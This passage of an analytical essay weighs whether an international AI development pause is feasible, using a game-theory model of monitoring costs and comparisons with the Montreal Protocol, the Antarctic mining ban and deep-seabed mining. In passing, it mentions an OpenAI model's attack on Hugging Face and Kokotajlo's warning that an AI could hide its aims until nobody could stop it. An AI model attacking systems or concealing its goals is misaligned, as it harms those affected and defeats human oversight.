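By month 18.9, monitoring costs as much as the countries gain by cooperating. If monitoring were half as expensive, they could keep cooperating until at least month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36 and a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up. If monitoring were twice as expensive, they would never start cooperating. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the pause to month 25.5 by making cooperation safer and so more valuable.

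These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs and says their values are not based on evidence. He also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader, even temporarily, would be a decisive advantage. But in his simulation, a follower that overtook the leader would still reach the final stage of AI development after it.

More fear of catastrophe doesn't always make a pause easier to agree in this model. In Gan's scenario where racing from the start brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would be too frightened to restart development even if it caught the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made the race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, greater fear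 always makes pausing more attractive, but nobody there has to punish a cheat.

Gan's results favour a short pause, but an early one would probably have to last longer because researchers would start with weaker models. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the one in Gan's main example. However, the follower catches up faster only because compute keeps growing. If a treaty also froze the supply of chips, or had new ones destroyed when it collapsed, the countries could pause for much longer, though this would add to the economic cost.

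### Political will in 2026

Public support for a pause was high before most of the recent rise in AI's value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that about 60% of Americans supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, and that in October 2025 the institute found 64% opposed developing superintelligence until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. The questions differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The institute also campaigns for a halt, so the wording of its poll may have raised the 64% figure. Public support isn't enough to bring about a pause, since the US government didn't impose one in either year. People who want a pause can still vote on other issues, such as the price of food.

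*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also treats government action as a sign of rising fear. In 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of catastrophic risks. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. None of these measures required anyone to stop developing AI, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. They show that governments were worried enough to take inexpensive steps, such as testing models and holding summits.

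The American government has since shown more interest. In July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. People discussing Grace's argument pointed to recent government controls on Anthropic's Fable model and a request that OpenAI delay a release as proof that Washington could move quickly. But a company can delay a release and keep training its next model, so these measures are far less of a burden than a pause. China's top diplomat said in June that Beijing was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor, but that is also far from accepting a limit.

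Companies' statements have moved further. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers verifiably did the same, and OpenAI wrote that coordination, including slowing frontier development, would become more important. These statements don't require the companies to give up anything until their competitors agree, and Amodei still opposes a pause. But they suggest that some companies see themselves in the middle range of the game, where each would stop if it could trust the others. Inspections could help build that trust, unlike another opinion poll.

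### Could a crisis open a window?

Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. A serious accident could raise governments' fear of AI in days, while the cost of a pause changes over months or years. A pause could therefore become possible even after its cost had risen a lot.

The cost would still affect how much time governments had to act. Suppose a pause would cost $600 billion, and a government normally thinks the reduction in danger is worth $200 billion. An accident raises that value to $1,600 billion, but the value then halves every six months as people's attention moves on. The government would accept a pause only in the first eight and a half months or so after the accident. If the pause cost $1,200 billion, that period would shrink to about two and a half months,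 and at $2,000 billion the government wouldn't accept a pause even immediately after the accident.

The kind of crisis also matters. If an AI escaped an American company's control and damaged the United States, other governments would have reason to fear their own systems. But if one country used AI to cripple another's power grid, the attacker's rivals might conclude that they needed better AI immediately. Both events would make AI look more dangerous, but the attack would also make falling behind look much riskier.

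Small incidents, such as the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, haven't led governments to agree a pause so far. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there may be no useful warning, because an AI system that understood its situation could hide its aims until nobody could stop it. Someone who expects that kind of failure has little reason to wait for a crisis before seeking a pause.

After a clear warning, the American government could probably order its largest AI companies to stop within days, but agreeing on inspections with China would take much longer. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If governments started that work only after an accident, the window in the example would close before they had finished.

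## What happened in other agreements when the cost of restraint changed?

Low cost seems to make a limit possible, but it doesn't make governments adopt one. Governments banned mining in Antarctica when nobody could profit from it, but three years earlier they had agreed to allow it. They limited ozone-destroying chemicals while most substitutes still cost several times as much. Growing commercial interest in deep-seabed mining has been followed by both more support for a moratorium and more attempts to mine.

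### Montreal: a limit before cheap substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, argued for delay. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports a DuPont spokesman's estimate that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont later explained that it had expected ozone to thin only gradually, leaving time for more research.

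Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were cheap. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. European governments refused to follow, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its ban. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that this proposal would have cost Americans almost nothing, since they had already made the change.

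DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that producers abandoned their research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and saw little sign of regulation that would make customers pay the difference. Years of waiting did little to lower the cost of restraint. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that in 1987 a team of experts working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

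Fear of ozone loss rose before the cost of limiting CFCs fell. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company announced its support for international limits.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and had become a low-profit commodity. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that substitutes promised higher margins because fewer companies could make them, but that nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so a treaty would create the market. Most customers could afford the higher price. If a refrigerator needed 0.2 kilograms of CFC at $1.50 per kilogram, the CFC would cost 30 cents. A substitute at five times the price would add $1.20 to the refrigerator's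 cost, not counting any redesign.

Inside the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted strong controls and budget officials opposed them. A study by the Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by making the required cuts even if no other country had. Britain, France and Italy urged caution, and Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had a valuable export business to protect.

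In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* lists the terms as a freeze at 1986 levels from 1990, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999. DuPont had wanted a slower transition but preferred the treaty to stricter American law. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Stephen Andersen, then at the EPA, recalls more resistance from industry as a whole, saying that companies opposed the deal until the signing and were "flabbergasted" when it went through.

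### Did the treaty make the substitutes cheaper?

Sunstein thinks the treaty suited American manufacturers because they had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mention any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. The number was low and flat until 1987, then rose steeply. Compared with patents on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, it rose by about 400%. A more cautious method, which compares the substitutes as a group with a weighted mix of other chemicals, gives an increase of about 135%.

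Dugoua found that patents on the substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had already developed the substitutes secretly and were waiting for the treaty to create a market, patents should have jumped within a few months, as rivals rushed to register what they had. The gradual climb suggests that most of the work came after the treaty, although chemists had known the basic molecules for decades.

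The scientific evidence changed as well as the treaty. In March 1988 a scientific panel confirmed the link between CFCs and the ozone hole, and found unexpected ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for chemicals with no use in consumer products as for those with one, so pressure from shoppers probably wasn't the main cause. But the new evidence would also have led companies to expect stricter laws, with or without the treaty, and patent counts can't separate that effect from the treaty's.

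Once companies had to look for alternatives, many found ways to avoid the expensive chemicals. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances under the protocol, and only about 15% of their former uses had moved to the related chemicals called HFCs. Governments also tightened the protocol repeatedly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the United States moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995.

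Some early estimates of the cost of restricting CFCs were too high, and others were too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts with later market prices. Estimates from 1986 were far too high for the two main CFCs but slightly too low for a third, which electronics firms used for cleaning. Estimates from 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

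Total costs were small in any case. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of the phase-out at about $2 billion a year for the United States, or roughly 0.03% of GDP. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed the policy, forecast much higher costs of $44.5–99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the top of that range averages less than 0.2% of GDP a year.

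### Trade bans and payments

The United States had its own good reasons to cut CFCs, but a poor country planning to sell its first refrigerators did not. Members of the Montreal Protocol therefore agreed to stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to ban imports of goods made using CFCs, such as circuit boards. In 1990 they set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching.

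The two measures reinforce each other. Suppose phasing out CFCs would cost a country $100 million, and staying outside would cost it $10 million in lost exports for each trading partner that had joined. The country would gain by joining only if more than ten partners had joined. If the fund paid $60 million of the cost, five would be enough.

India followed roughly this path. It had planned to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join, but it signed in 1992 as its export market shrank and the fund offered help. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

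The payments have continued because governments keep adding chemicals. In 2016, for example, they added HFCs because of the chemicals' effect on the climate. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports a contribution to the fund of just under $1 billion, the largest at that point. In July 2026 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reported expert estimates that the fund would need $1.2–1.7 billion for 2027–29.

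Countries can therefore use a treaty to change the cost of joining instead of just waiting for it to fall. The trade ban made staying outside more expensive, the fund made joining cheaper, and the limits gave companies a reason to improve the substitutes.

### Antarctica: giving up mines that didn't exist

The ban on mining in Antarctica is the clearest case of governments agreeing to a ban that cost them almost nothing at the time. No company had found a deposit there worth mining, and thick ice covers nearly all of the continent. Countries gave up the chance of a profit far in the future.

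Suppose a country thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a mine will earn it $50 billion in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that prospect is worth about $440 million today:

0.1 × $50 billion ÷ 1.05<sup>50</sup> ≈ $0.44 billion

If geologists later confirm the deposit and the profit is only ten years away, that profit is worth about $31 billion, and the same ban costs seventy times as much as before.

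Before choosing a ban, governments drew up a minerals convention that would have permitted mining under strict controls. According to Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, fear of unregulated mining led the members of the Antarctic Treaty to negotiate the convention, which they completed in June 1988. Australia and France, which both claim parts of Antarctica, refused to ratify it in 1989, and it couldn't take effect without them. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade records that 19 countries signed it and none ratified it.

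The objections to a ban came mainly from governments that had worked for the convention. The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security* says New Zealand was "appalled" to lose a diplomatic victory, and that Britain and the United States wouldn't have expected their ally to undo the deal. Yet in October 1991 the treaty's members signed the Madrid Protocol, which took effect in 1998. Tracey's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* quotes its central rule: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited".

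The value of Antarctic minerals hardly changed between 1988 and 1991, so a change in cost can't explain why governments switched from regulated mining to a ban. Concern for the environment had grown, however. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, and a supply ship sank off the Antarctic Peninsula. The low cost of a ban probably still helped, because no mining company had an existing business to lose when Australia and France changed their positions.

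The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though people sometimes say it expires in 2048. Until then, the countries with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can change the ban only by unanimous agreement. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference under Article 25 of the treaty's environmental protocol. A majority of the protocol's members could then adopt a change, as long as that majority included three-quarters of the 26 countries that had voting rights in 1991. The change would take effect only after three-quarters of the current voting countries had ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones. Even then, the ban would stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

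Article 25 also allows countries to withdraw under certain conditions, a provision the United States had sought. If a change adopted at a review conference has not taken effect within three years, any country can leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. The earliest a country could leave this way is about 2053.

The ban has lasted, but nobody has yet found a mineral deposit that would make it expensive to keep. The ban shows that governments can agree to a cheap limit, but it is much weaker evidence that they would keep to one after its cost had risen seventyfold.

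### The deep seabed: a limit under pressure

Parts of the deep ocean floor hold potato-sized lumps of rock, called nodules, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s many companies expected to mine them soon. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to control mining there and share the benefits. The United States, under Ronald Reagan, refused to sign, largely because of these rules, and several other industrial countries also stayed out.

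Metal prices then fell, and mining began to look decades away. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules to suit the industrial countries, and most of those countries joined. That fits the idea that limits are easier to accept when they cost less. But the rules had also become looser, so the two causes are as hard to separate here as they are with the Paris Agreement.

The United States never joined. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license mining in international waters. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the legality of such licensing under international law is disputed.

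Interest in the metals has since returned. *Deep sea mining in 2026* (Murray, 2026) links this to national security and to the energy transition, which needs metals for batteries and other equipment. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied to the United States for many of the areas its subsidiaries were already exploring under ISA contracts.

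In July 2025 the ISA opened an inquiry into whether the company was keeping to those contracts, and in June 2026 two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal. The ISA's council still extended one of the exploration contracts the following month. In September conservation groups sued the American government over its handling of the company's application. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13%, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

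Nobody yet knows whether deep-sea mining would be profitable. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed in American federal waters, where the ISA has no authority. That is about 19 cents an acre, so low that the bid looks speculative. But a government that wants its own supply of metals might support mining even at a loss.

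Support for a moratorium on deep-sea mining has grown at the same time. Croatia became the 38th country to back one in July 2025, according to Radio Free's *Governments at ISA must establish a moratorium on deep sea mining* (2025). Campaigners counted 46 by August 2026 in Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026). Governments had less reason to call for a moratorium when nobody was about to start mining. However, the supporters make up only about a quarter of the ISA's members, and many of the 46 have no mining company to restrain.

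IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* describes other members that want commercial mining and worry about delays to the rules, which were still unfinished after the July 2026 talks. All the members present supported the ISA's exclusive right to regulate mining in international waters, but they can't impose that on the United States, and they have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Common Dreams suggests that other countries and companies might refuse to do business with The Metals Company, which would be a weaker, voluntary form of such a ban.

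### How much three cases can support

Montreal and Antarctica are consistent with the claim that governments accept limits more easily when restraint is cheap, and the seabed dispute is consistent with the claim that limits come under strain when restraint gets more expensive. But three cases are very little evidence. Suppose a limit succeeds 60% of the time when restraint is cheap and 40% of the time when it is expensive. The chance of two successes when restraint is cheap and one failure when it is expensive is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If cost made no difference and every limit had a 50% chance of success, it would be 12.5%. The result is therefore less than twice as likely if cost matters, even if the seabed rules count as a failure, and it is too early to say that they do.

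That calculation also assumes the cases were picked at random, but people study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded. Anyone looking for cheap limits that lasted will find some, whether or not cost usually matters.

These cases weaken the argument for waiting until restraint costs less. CFC producers stopped working on substitutes when they expected no limit on CFCs, and patents on substitutes rose only after governments agreed to a limit. Supporters of an early AI pause could also learn from the Antarctic mining ban, which continues unless governments agree on rules to replace it. A pause with a fixed end date would need a new agreement each time it expired, and by then pausing might cost more.

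AI differs from all three cases in how much the companies and governments involved think it is worth. DuPont could give up CFCs, which earned 2% of its revenue, and hope to make more from the replacement, while frontier models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. No government thought that CFCs or Antarctic minerals would determine which country was the most powerful. Seabed metals are a little closer to AI, because the American government wants them partly for national security, and the United States has stayed outside the shared rules on mining them since 1982.
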